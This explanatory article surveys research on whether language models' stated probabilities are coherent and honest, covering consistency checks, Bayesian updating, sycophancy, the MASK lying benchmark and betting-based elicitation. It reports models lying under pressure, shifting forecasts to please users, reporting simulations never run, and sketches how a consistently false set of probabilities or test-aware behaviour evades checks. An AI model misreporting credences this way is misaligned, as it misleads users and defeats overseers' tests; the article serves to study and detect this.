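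In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added a note in which the person requesting the forecast might mention having had coffee, a phone battery at 70 per cent, optimism about the stock, or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Most of these notes made the answers less coherent, and the gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects. At worst, incoherence rose about tenfold. Even if optimism carries some information about a stock, a forecaster who uses it should still give coherent answers. One possible explanation is that mentioning "70" moves every answer towards 70. If the probabilities of an event and its negation both rise from 50 to 55 per cent, they no longer add up to 100 per cent.

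Naming the company and quoting a headline about it gave the model useful information but made its answers less coherent. Listing how often recent returns had landed in each range made them more coherent. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one question, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, so the model could evidently make its figures add up when it gave them together.

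They also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The mean guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for those forecasts yet, but the coherence test works as well as it does for tomorrow's return.

Andrews and Sarkar stress that they measured the coherence of responses, which may or may not correspond to a model's beliefs.

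### Ten checks on news and politics

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of ordinary news events against ten separate rules, rather than using one measure for a whole set of events. In the table, A might be "the governments sign the water treaty by 30 June" and B "both parliaments ratify it by December". The last two columns give the correlation, across models, between inconsistency on each check and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

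| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy | Does always saying 50% pass? | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A + not A = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A = A in other words | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A ≤ B, if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is at most the smaller of A and B, and at least A + B − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
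| Or | "A or B" is at least the larger of A and B, and at most A + B | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | A + B = "A or B" + "A and B" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" = A + "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A × "B if A" = "A and B" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | A × "B if A" × "C if A and B" = "A, B and C" | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A = "A if B" × B + "A if not B" × (1 − B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

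Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its negation. They measured seriousness by the profit an opponent could guarantee in a kind of market where mistakes near 0 and 1 lose more money. For example, the probabilities 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation sum to 1.10, and 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90. Both sums are off by 0.10, but the measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites and 24 per cent of the "and" checks.

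Averaged over all ten checks, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on news questions. Part of this probably reflects general ability, since the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best, and a model that always answers 50 per cent fails both. Negation, the easiest check for a user to try, predicted accuracy on one set of questions, but on the other set the models that were more inconsistent on it were slightly more accurate.

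Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions to satisfy a consistency check. The adjusted forecasts did better on that check but not reliably on others, and their accuracy, measured by Brier score, did not reliably improve. So a tester can use consistency to compare existing models, but the comparison may become unreliable once developers aim for consistency directly.

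### Where newer models pass

Early results were poor. In 2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reported systematic errors like those people make. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task designed for people, and it did much better. Its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%, but it still made some conjunction errors, in which "A and B" gets a higher probability than one of its parts.

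A model's consistency depends as much on how the tester asks the questions as on which model answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built related questions from real forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95 per cent on a review site. They tested three rules: probabilities should add up, a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, more than half the scenarios produced a Dutch book (a set of bets at the model's stated probabilities that loses money whatever happens) for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma-4-31B, a downloadable Google model, failed about 3 per cent.

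Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next. This is plausible, but passing a consistency check within one chat is weak evidence even of a temporary credence. A model that has written "60 per cent" can get "40 per cent" for the negation by subtraction, whatever its credence in the event. Asking the questions in separate chats is a stricter test because the model cannot work from its earlier answers.

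### When news arrives, and when it doesn't

Coherence also constrains how forecasts change. Suppose an assistant gives the water treaty a 70 per cent chance of being signed on time, and then a minister cancels a trip to the other capital. Before the news, the assistant said that such a cancellation had a 10 per cent chance if the governments were going to sign on time and a 40 per cent chance if they were not. By Bayes' rule, its new probability of a signature should be

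0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.19, or about 37 per cent.

A tester can compare this calculated probability with the one the assistant gives after hearing the news. The calculation uses only the assistant's own numbers, so the tester doesn't need to know how likely cancelled trips really are.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made this comparison with token probabilities. For example, they measured how much a sentence about preferring social observers raised the probability of "Jane Austen" over "William Shakespeare" as the writer's favourite author. They worked in log odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. On this scale, Bayes' rule adds the weight of the evidence to the previous figure. The correlation between the changes Bayes' rule required and the actual changes rose with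 model size, reaching 0.74 in the best models.

All the models changed their probabilities too little, though. The ten models for which Imran and colleagues give details typically made 29 to 48 per cent of the required change. In the treaty example, an assistant that made 40 per cent of the required change would go from 70 per cent to about 57, instead of to 37. These models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained only on next-token prediction. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor measure of the beliefs a model would act on.

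Other studies differ on whether models go wrong in their initial probabilities or in how they update them. In experiments with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that their errors came mostly from poor initial probabilities. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared models' updated probabilities with those implied by the models' own initial probabilities and found that the two did not consistently match. Poor initial probabilities cannot explain that mismatch, because the calculation starts from whatever initial probabilities the model gave.

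Models' probabilities are much more consistent when they reason in writing first. Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions and compared the probability they gave each animal with the one implied by their own estimates of how well each animal fitted each answer. Without reasoning, the two soon diverged. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In an invented world of proteins, where the prompt supplied every probability needed, reasoning models came close to the exact answer. That task shows that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it has been given, but not that its own opinions follow the rule. In a harder version with no exact formula, models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer once it could run code.

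A coherent forecaster expects the changes in its probability to average zero, so the probability should not drift without news. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a related test, checking whether a model's probability equals the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible finding.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. Its earlier answers contained no new information about the world, yet the average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling down. When Kim and colleagues first showed the model five answers it had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that a record of its own answers gives the model information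 about its uncertainty. But the probabilities may also have settled only because the model was continuing the pattern in its earlier answers. The guessing game of Luo and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a model can change its secret choice while all its visible answers remain consistent with each other.

### What a failure proves

Suppose an assistant says in one session that the treaty has a 60 per cent chance of being signed, and in another that it has a 60 per cent chance of not being signed. It might have misreported one or both of its credences. Or it might have honestly reported two credences that are inconsistent, because the word "not" leads it to think about the matter differently. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a violation counts against the combination of two assumptions, that the model's beliefs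 are coherent and that the measurement reflects them.

Matta and colleagues asked models factual questions with two steps, like "In which country was the director of this film born?", and then asked the second step alone, with the director's name supplied. A model that answers the full question correctly must also have the second step right, so it should never be more confident about the full question than about the second step. They sampled 16 answers to each question and took the share that agreed as the model's confidence. By this measure, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters was more confident about the full question in 31 per cent of cases. But they acknowledge that agreement between answers may not measure the model's credence, so its credences may not be inconsistent.

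When the same model stated its confidence in words, it broke the rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions. This was because it claimed to be almost certain nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong, which left little room for one confidence to exceed another. The overstatement showed up in a different check, where the model's confidences in its various answers to a single question added up to about 6 on average instead of 1.

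A model can misreport its beliefs in the same way however the tester words the question. Its stated probabilities may therefore be incoherent even if its beliefs aren't, although Matta and colleagues suggest that if a measure gives the same result for different wordings, any remaining incoherence must lie in the model's beliefs.

Measuring a model's credences in two ways can sometimes show that at least one of the measurements is wrong. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The token probabilities of "yes" for the two questions added up to less than 1 on average, and the model favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities out, they added up to more than 1 on average, and it favoured "yes" for both questions in 47 pairs. Unless the request for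 a written number changed the model's credences, at most one of these sets of figures can match them, even if the credences are incoherent.

Incoherence does not prove that an assistant is badly calibrated either. Suppose half of a set of treaties get signed, and an assistant gives 100 per cent to each of those and 0 to the rest. Asked whether each treaty will go unsigned, it always says 50 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated on both kinds of question, although its two figures for any one treaty add up to 150 or 50 per cent. Kato (2026) gives this example in abstract form in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* and proves that calibration on every kind of question requires coherence only on average. If the averages are incoherent, the tester knows before learning any outcome that some of the answers are miscalibrated.

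### A false story that passes every check

Suppose an assistant has a credence of 20 per cent that the governments will sign the treaty, but reports 60 per cent. If the user then asks for the probability that they won't sign, it reports 40 per cent. The two reports add up to 100 per cent, so the assistant passes the consistency check, although both are 40 points away from its credences.

Asking more questions may not expose a false probability. The assistant can invent a complete set of false probabilities by multiplying its credence in every outcome in which the governments sign the treaty by 3, and its credence in every other outcome by 0.5. The new figures still add up to 1 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1), so they obey all the laws of probability. The table assumes a credence of 0.5 that the parliaments will ratify the treaty if the governments sign it, and uses the earlier estimates for a cancelled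 trip.

| Question | Credence | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will they sign? | 0.20 | 60% |
| Will they fail to sign? | 0.80 | 40% |
| Will they sign and the parliaments ratify? | 0.10 | 30% |
| If they sign, will the parliaments ratify? | 0.50 | 50% |
| Will they sign, now that the minister has cancelled? | 0.06 | 27% |

These answers pass the negation and conditional checks and follow Bayes' rule. The stated odds of a signature are six times the assistant's real odds both before and after the cancellation. The ratio will stay the same after any further news if the assistant is honest about the strength of the evidence. Passing a coherence check therefore doesn't distinguish an honest forecaster from one that consistently works from a false starting point.

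An honest assistant can also fail these checks. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that a decision maker can really hold beliefs that are not fully coherent. If an assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the signature will happen and 0.6 that it won't, answering 60 per cent to both questions is honest. Answering 50 per cent to both would pass the negation check, but neither answer would match its credence.

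Consistency checks are still useful against cruder misreporting. If an assistant adds 20 points to the probability of any event the user mentions, credences of 0.2 in an event and 0.8 in its negation become 40 and 100 per cent, which fail the negation check because they add up to 140. Hedging is harder to catch. An assistant that moves every figure halfway to 50 per cent would report 35 and 65 per cent, which pass. The hedging can be detected by asking about three outcomes, such as signed and ratified, signed but not ratified, and not signed. Credences of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 become 30, 30 and 65 per cent, which add up to 125. A tester who suspects hedging should therefore ask about three or more exclusive outcomes in separate sessions.

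Li, He and Li found something like this in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. It gave single labels about 5 points too much and "either of the other two" about 4 points too little, which is what hedging towards 50 per cent would do. But hedging should also have lowered its figures for "not this label", yet those were about right on average. Hedging alone does not explain Jev's answers, and its credences may themselves depend on how the question describes the event.

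## Does the stated probability change with the audience or the stakes?

An assistant that gives everyone the same consistent but false account of its beliefs can pass every coherence check. But an assistant that misreports to please people has a reason to give different people different answers. A tester can look for this by holding the evidence fixed and varying only who asks, who will read the answer, or what the assistant stands to gain. A credence depends on the evidence, so an honest report of it should stay the same unless the change in audience or stakes is itself evidence about the event.

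### An election question put three ways

Suppose Governor Reyes is seeking re-election in November, and in September a tester asks an assistant how likely she is to win. The tester asks once with no comment, once adding "I'll be voting for her", and once adding "I'll be voting against her", pasting the same polls into a new session each time.

The assistant's answers to the same question vary, so the tester has to measure that variation first. Suppose 50 answers to the neutral question average 58 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Two single answers will then often differ by 8 points or more, so a supporter getting 66 per cent where a neutral user got 58 is only weak evidence that the audience matters. Averages of 50 answers vary less. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/50) = 1.2 points, so chance produces a gap of more than 2.4 points only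 about one time in twenty.

| Version | Average of 50 answers | Gap from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58% | |
| Neutral, asked again | 59% | +1 |
| "I've just had lunch" | 57% | −1 |
| "I'll be voting for her" | 66% | +8 |
| "I'll be voting against her" | 51% | −7 |

The remark about lunch is a control, since irrelevant notes can also move a forecast. Here it makes no difference, but the voters' remarks do. If the assistant had the same credence in every session, its typical answers to at least two of the three kinds of user were misreports, though we can't tell from this test which ones.

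*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that the positions ten models expressed on ten political topics shifted with the user's stated ideology. Those positions were opinions on policy, however, not forecasts.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

A voter's support for Reyes is slight evidence that she will win. Suppose she will get 52 per cent of the vote if she wins and 48 per cent if she loses. A randomly chosen voter is then 0.52 / 0.48 = 1.083 times as likely to support her if she is going to win as if she is going to lose. Multiplying the neutral odds of 0.58 / 0.42 by 1.083 gives a probability of about 60 per cent. The same calculation for an opposing voter gives about 56 per cent.

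So an honest assistant could say 60 per cent to one user and 56 per cent to the other, but not 66 and 51. To justify 66 per cent, the remark would have to be 1.4 times as likely if Reyes were going to win as if Reyes were going to lose. One voter's preference is not evidence that strong, though a remark from a campaign manager who had seen private polls might be.

Researchers can rarely calculate how much evidence an opinion provides, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities models give when the prompt contains no opinion, when it says a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and when the user states the same belief. If a model treats opinions purely as evidence, "I believe" should change its probability about as much as "Daniel believes". The tasks include forecasting how negotiations will end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally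 acceptable.

The user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by 0.398 on average, enough to turn 50 per cent into 60. Most of that rise (0.323) also appeared when the opinion was a third person's. In Claude Haiku 4.5 the total rise was 0.152, enough to turn 50 per cent into 54, and a little under half of it came from the opinion being the user's rather than a third person's. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, would have gone from 50 to 76 per cent in response to the user's opinion and hardly moved in response to a third person's.

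Agreeing with the user sometimes improved the model's stated probability. When a model had adjusted its probability too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion tended to push its answer closer to the figure that Bayes' rule implied from the model's own estimates. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason. It resembles, on a smaller scale, the case of Assistant A, whose misreport cancelled the error in its credence.

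### How far newer models bend

Most of those models are small or old. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models, including the flagships of August 2026, on 349 claims about the world. For each claim, the researchers generated 32 prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. Their score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, both in log odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

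The table converts some of the scores into probabilities. It assumes a claim for which the model's probability would be 50 per cent with an undecided user, and shows how that probability changes as the user's apparent belief goes from 20 to 80 per cent.

| Model | Score in conversation | Model's belief | Score when given a task | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | 50% to 50% | +19 | 43% to 57% |
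| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | 48% to 52% | +18 | 44% to 56% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | 44% to 56% | +65 | 29% to 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | 40% to 60% | +70 | 27% to 73% |

The task scores come from prompts that assume the claim is true and ask for a piece of work, such as a sign or a report. All 18 models went along with the user more on these prompts. So an assistant that gives Reyes's supporters and opponents the same forecast in conversation might still overstate her chances when it drafts a campaign leaflet.

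Botas and colleagues had two other models read each answer and estimate what its writer would consider a fair bet on the claim, so these figures are not stated probabilities. The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking of models, but it did affect the size of the scores. A model could also keep its stated probability fixed while its prose became warmer, or change the probability while its prose stayed the same.

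### Pleasing the user or believing the user

A sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, may be misreporting its credence. Or it may have given the user's word too much weight and changed its credence, in which case its report is honest. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by changing only who would see the answer.

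Shapira and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong answer. In one condition they told the model that the user would see its reply, and in the other that only a private grader would. The user's mistake pulled the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both. The models' choices in a side decision, where the best option depended on who received the reply, showed that they had distinguished the two conditions.

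This counts against the idea that the models knew better and were flattering the reader, but it isn't conclusive. In both conditions the models were told that only factual correctness affected the score, which removed much of the reason to flatter anyone. A habit of agreement learned in training could also persist when the user isn't looking.

Studies conflict on whether models weigh a user's opinion as evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more reliable. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which tested earlier models, found that models agreed with users' wrong, unsupported opinions 63.7 per cent of the time on average. It barely mattered whether users claimed to be beginners or advanced, though a model weighing their opinions as evidence would give more weight to the advanced users.

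A model that gives a steady answer may also be ignoring good evidence. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. But Opus 5 also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, and half of that source's suggestions corrected the model's own mistakes. The election test therefore needs a version in which the probability should change, such as one with a large new poll.

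### Statements under pressure

The best-known test of this kind, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a reason to lie. It has 1,500 cases, each built around a checkable proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. The model also answers separate neutral prompts about the same proposition, with nothing at stake.

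The researchers ask the tested model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another model then reads the statement made under pressure and records which answer, if any, the statement gives. If that answer differs from the belief, the statement counts as a lie. Evasive statements don't count as lies, and neither do statements on which the tested model has no consistent belief.

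Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4 per cent of them.

The top scores have since risen. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, the best model avoids lying in 96.3 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning in 95.3 per cent and DeepSeek R1 in 57.3 per cent. Evasion and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses and count in a model's favour, so vague answers can raise its score. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* gives preliminary results for seven newer models. Two are much more honest than the earlier trend between computing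 power and honesty would predict, but most of the others still fit it.

### Does a neutral question get the true belief?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its consistent answer when it is not under pressure to lie. But training also shapes the answer to a neutral question. If raters rewarded caution, the assistant could have lowered its neutral estimate for Reyes to 58 per cent, and the 66 per cent it gave her supporters could be closer to what it believes. There is some reason to trust neutral answers about settled facts, because the most capable models got more than 70 per cent of them right, but nobody can check a forecast that way before the election.

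Anthropic, which has used MASK scenarios in its own research, argues that something has gone wrong, whether or not we call it lying, if a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure, and then defends that answer when challenged. That is fair for flat contradictions, but less clear for a model writing as a press officer, which may not be asserting anything in its own voice.

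To use the method on probabilities, a tester would have to change several things:

- **The belief.** Neutral answers of 56, 58 and 61 per cent are not identical, but they don't show that the assistant has no credence. The tester should record their average and spread.
- **The lie.** A different number is no longer enough. The gap has to exceed the noise and be large enough to matter. With a standard deviation of 6 points, catching a real shift of 3 points in 80 per cent of tests takes about 63 answers to each version.
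- **The statement.** "Reyes will win" agrees with a belief that she is more likely than not to win, but it overstates a credence of 0.58. The pressure prompt should ask for a figure.
- **The evidence.** Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed new evidence and, where possible, set their scenarios in years covered by the models' training data. A forecast is about the future, so every version needs the same dated file of news.

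For example, the tester could ask for a letter to donors that includes Reyes's chance of winning, and add that the campaign will renew its contract for the assistant only if the letter impresses the donors. The contract doesn't affect the vote, so if the chance given in the letters averages 74 per cent, the evidence doesn't explain the extra 16 points.

### Private reasoning and public bets

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) varied who could see a model's stated probability. Ten models debated policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the model wrote private reasoning and a bet from 0 to 100 representing its chance of winning. In three of the four conditions, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable, so the sensible bet was about 50. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance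 of winning was 50 per cent. The other two did not give the models this figure; bets were private in one and visible to both debaters in the other.

The models were about as overconfident in public as in private. Their opening bets averaged 64.1 in private and 63.5 in public, and their closing bets averaged 75.2 in private and 74.2 in public.

Prasad and Nguyen then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each bet matched the private reasoning behind it. When the reasoning gave a number, the judge found a mismatch in 20.4 per cent of public bets and 17.6 per cent of private ones. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models adjust their bets strategically when others can see them. But the reasoning gave a number for fewer than 190 bets in each condition, so the 2.8-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points and could easily be chance. Across all bets, the judge found a match 86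 per cent of the time in both conditions.

The judge's labels are also weak evidence. About half the time the reasoning contained no number, so Gemini had to guess one from phrases like "it's very close", and Prasad and Nguyen acknowledge that its reading of such language may be biased. The labels are also slightly inconsistent, since Gemini called 86 per cent of the private bets aligned but found only 77 per cent free of any misalignment. Under the betting rules given to the judge, a winner collected the opponent's stake, so raising one's own bet never increased the prize, and a bet that differed from the reasoning was not necessarily a false report of confidence.

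Some mismatches are still clear. One debater wrote that the contest was very close and that it would bet a bit more than 50 "in order to show how confident I am". Even this mismatch is between two things the model wrote, and its written reasoning may not show what produced the number.

### A misreport made to everyone

All these tests look for differences between answers, so they miss a misreport that never varies. Suppose the assistant's credence that Reyes will win is 75 per cent, but training has taught it to move every forecast towards 50 per cent. It says 58 per cent to her supporters, her opponents and neutral users, and would say the same to a private grader. It would get a perfect result even though every answer is 17 points below its credence. An assistant that recognises the test could also keep its answers steady only while being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names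 and silly scenarios partly because a model might take them as signs of a test.

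## Can bets reveal what the model believes?

Economists have long used bets to give people a reason to state their real credences, and researchers now offer bets to language models too. An assistant that always moves its forecasts towards 50 per cent would lose money if it had to bet at those odds, but it faces no such loss when a tester changes the audience.

Suppose a regional airline is running out of cash, and a supplier asks an assistant how likely the airline is to find a buyer by 31 March. The assistant's credence is 0.7, so its fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if a buyer appears is 70 cents. Under de Finetti's method, the assistant names a price, and an opponent then decides whether the assistant buys or sells the ticket at that price. Naming any price other than 70 cents can therefore cost the assistant money.

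### From a price to a score

De Finetti came to worry that a forecaster might choose a price by guessing what the opponent thinks, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. If the assistant knows that the opponent considers a buyer 90 per cent likely, it can name 88 cents. The opponent will then pay 88 cents for a ticket that the assistant values at 70.

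De Finetti's remedy was to remove the opponent and charge the forecaster a squared-error penalty, the Brier score. With a credence of 0.7, the assistant expects these penalties:

- If it says 70 per cent: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- If it says 90 per cent: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

By the earlier formula for expected squared error, reporting a number other than the credence raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference, here 0.2² = 0.04. Reporting the credence itself therefore gives the lowest expected penalty.

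The score works like a betting price because each increase in the stated probability is equivalent to a small bet. Moving from 69 to 70 per cent lowers the penalty by 0.0061 if a buyer appears and raises it by 0.0139 if none does. This is like buying a ticket that costs 0.0139 and pays 0.02 if a buyer appears, a price of 69.5 cents per dollar of payout. Moving from 70 to 71 per cent is like buying at 70.5 cents. An assistant that believes the probability is 70 per cent should accept the first bet and refuse the second, so it should state 70 per cent.

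Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the stated probability *q* and the outcome (1 or 0), instead of the square of that gap. An assistant that believed the event was 70 per cent likely would then expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This is lowest when *q* is 1, so its best answer would be 100 per cent.

### What the method assumes about the bettor

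A bet or a score reveals a forecaster's credence only if several conditions hold. The forecaster must want the payoff and value it equally whether or not the event occurs. The tester must know the forecaster's attitude to risk. Someone must eventually learn the outcome, and the forecast must not influence it.

A language model in a chat cannot spend its winnings, and "You have $100" is only text in its prompt, so a bet gives it no incentive to report its estimate accurately. It may still follow the instructions and work out which bet fits its estimate, but then the bet is just another way of asking for that estimate. A model that has learned to understate its confidence could also do so in its bets.

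Attitude to risk can distort a price considerably. Suppose a bettor has $100 and logarithmic utility, meaning it cares about proportional gains and losses. With a credence of 0.7, it would pay at most about $57 for a ticket that pays $100 and would want at least $78 to sell one. A tester who took the buying price for a credence would get 0.57 instead of 0.7. Small stakes reduce this problem. A tester can also tell a model which attitude to risk to adopt, but the model may not comply. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that weaker models often required more confidence when a prompt called a choice a bet, though the strongest model they tested treated bets and equivalent choices nearly alike.

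The value of the payoff can also depend on the event. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks for the probability of its own bankruptcy. If the airline pays the forecaster and will collapse without a buyer, the forecaster collects only if a buyer appears, so its best answer is 100 per cent. If the payment would keep half its value after a collapse, the best answer for a forecaster who believes a buyer has a 70 per cent chance of appearing is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82 per cent. The same problem arises with imaginary coins if the question is whether the game that uses them will be cancelled.

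Many one-off events resolve long after the chat is over. In theory, as Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still favours honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will apply it, but the incentive shrinks with that chance. If the assistant believes 70 per cent but says 90, its expected score is worse by 0.04 when scoring is certain and by 0.0004 when the chance of scoring is 1 per cent. Even a slight tendency to please the user could outweigh a penalty that small.

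Finally, suppliers who read a pessimistic forecast may refuse the airline credit and deter the buyer. Suppose the chance of a sale becomes whatever the assistant states. Both "5 per cent" and "70 per cent" would then be honest, but the expected penalty would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the second. The scoring rule therefore gives the assistant an incentive to make the sale unlikely. An adviser may also care about what the listener decides, which Lehmann treats as a separate problem requiring different incentives.

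### Seven models and a forecasting site

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared models' bets with the probabilities they gave. The study covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small downloadable models, all of which newer models have since outperformed.

Pal and colleagues began with a fair coin to check that the models could bet correctly. They gave each model $100 and a market price that put the chance of heads at 25 or 75 per cent. They told it either to maximise its expected money, which means staking everything on the underpriced side, or to maximise logarithmic utility, which means staking about $33 on that side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the ideal bet every time. Only Gemma 2 bet on the wrong side.

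The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first obtained each model's probability, both as a written number and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market odds, told it to form its own estimate, and required it to bet.

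Which side a model should bet on depends on how its probability compares with the market's. A model that gives an event 30 per cent when the market gives 20 should bet on the event, even though it thinks the event unlikely. No model bet on the side its probability favoured more than 79 per cent of the time in any setting. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against that side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal, on average, than if they had bet nothing.

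But the market odds are evidence, and the models saw them only when they placed their bets. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60 per cent and then sees that the market odds imply 45. If it combines the two figures, it might settle on 50. It should then bet less, but still on the event, because any compromise between 60 and 45 is above 45. If it adopts the market's 45 outright, neither side offers an expected profit, and a model that has to bet anyway will choose the side that matches its original probability about half the time. A model that did this on 42 per cent of questions and otherwise bet consistently would reach the 79 per cent mark. Deference to the market could therefore explain the best results, but not those below 50 per cent.

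Pal and colleagues never asked for the probability again once the odds were visible, so the mismatch could mean either that the model's estimate had changed or that the model did not use its estimate when betting. Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause, since the sides a model chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 0.9.

Some models may have bet on whichever outcome they rated more likely, whatever the price. A model that gives an event a 30 per cent chance when the market price implies 20 would then bet against the event when it should bet on it. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

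Pal and colleagues suggest that their measures of confidence may miss whatever the models act on, or that the models may have no fixed confidence. If a model had the same credence throughout and knew how to bet on it, the mismatch would show that its stated probability was not its credence. The experiment establishes neither condition, so it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Large stakes on easy sums

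In a pilot study from December 2025, models' stakes were much more informative. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each answer was correct. In the betting version, they started with a million LLMCoin, an invented currency, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. They learned the results after each of four rounds.

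| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
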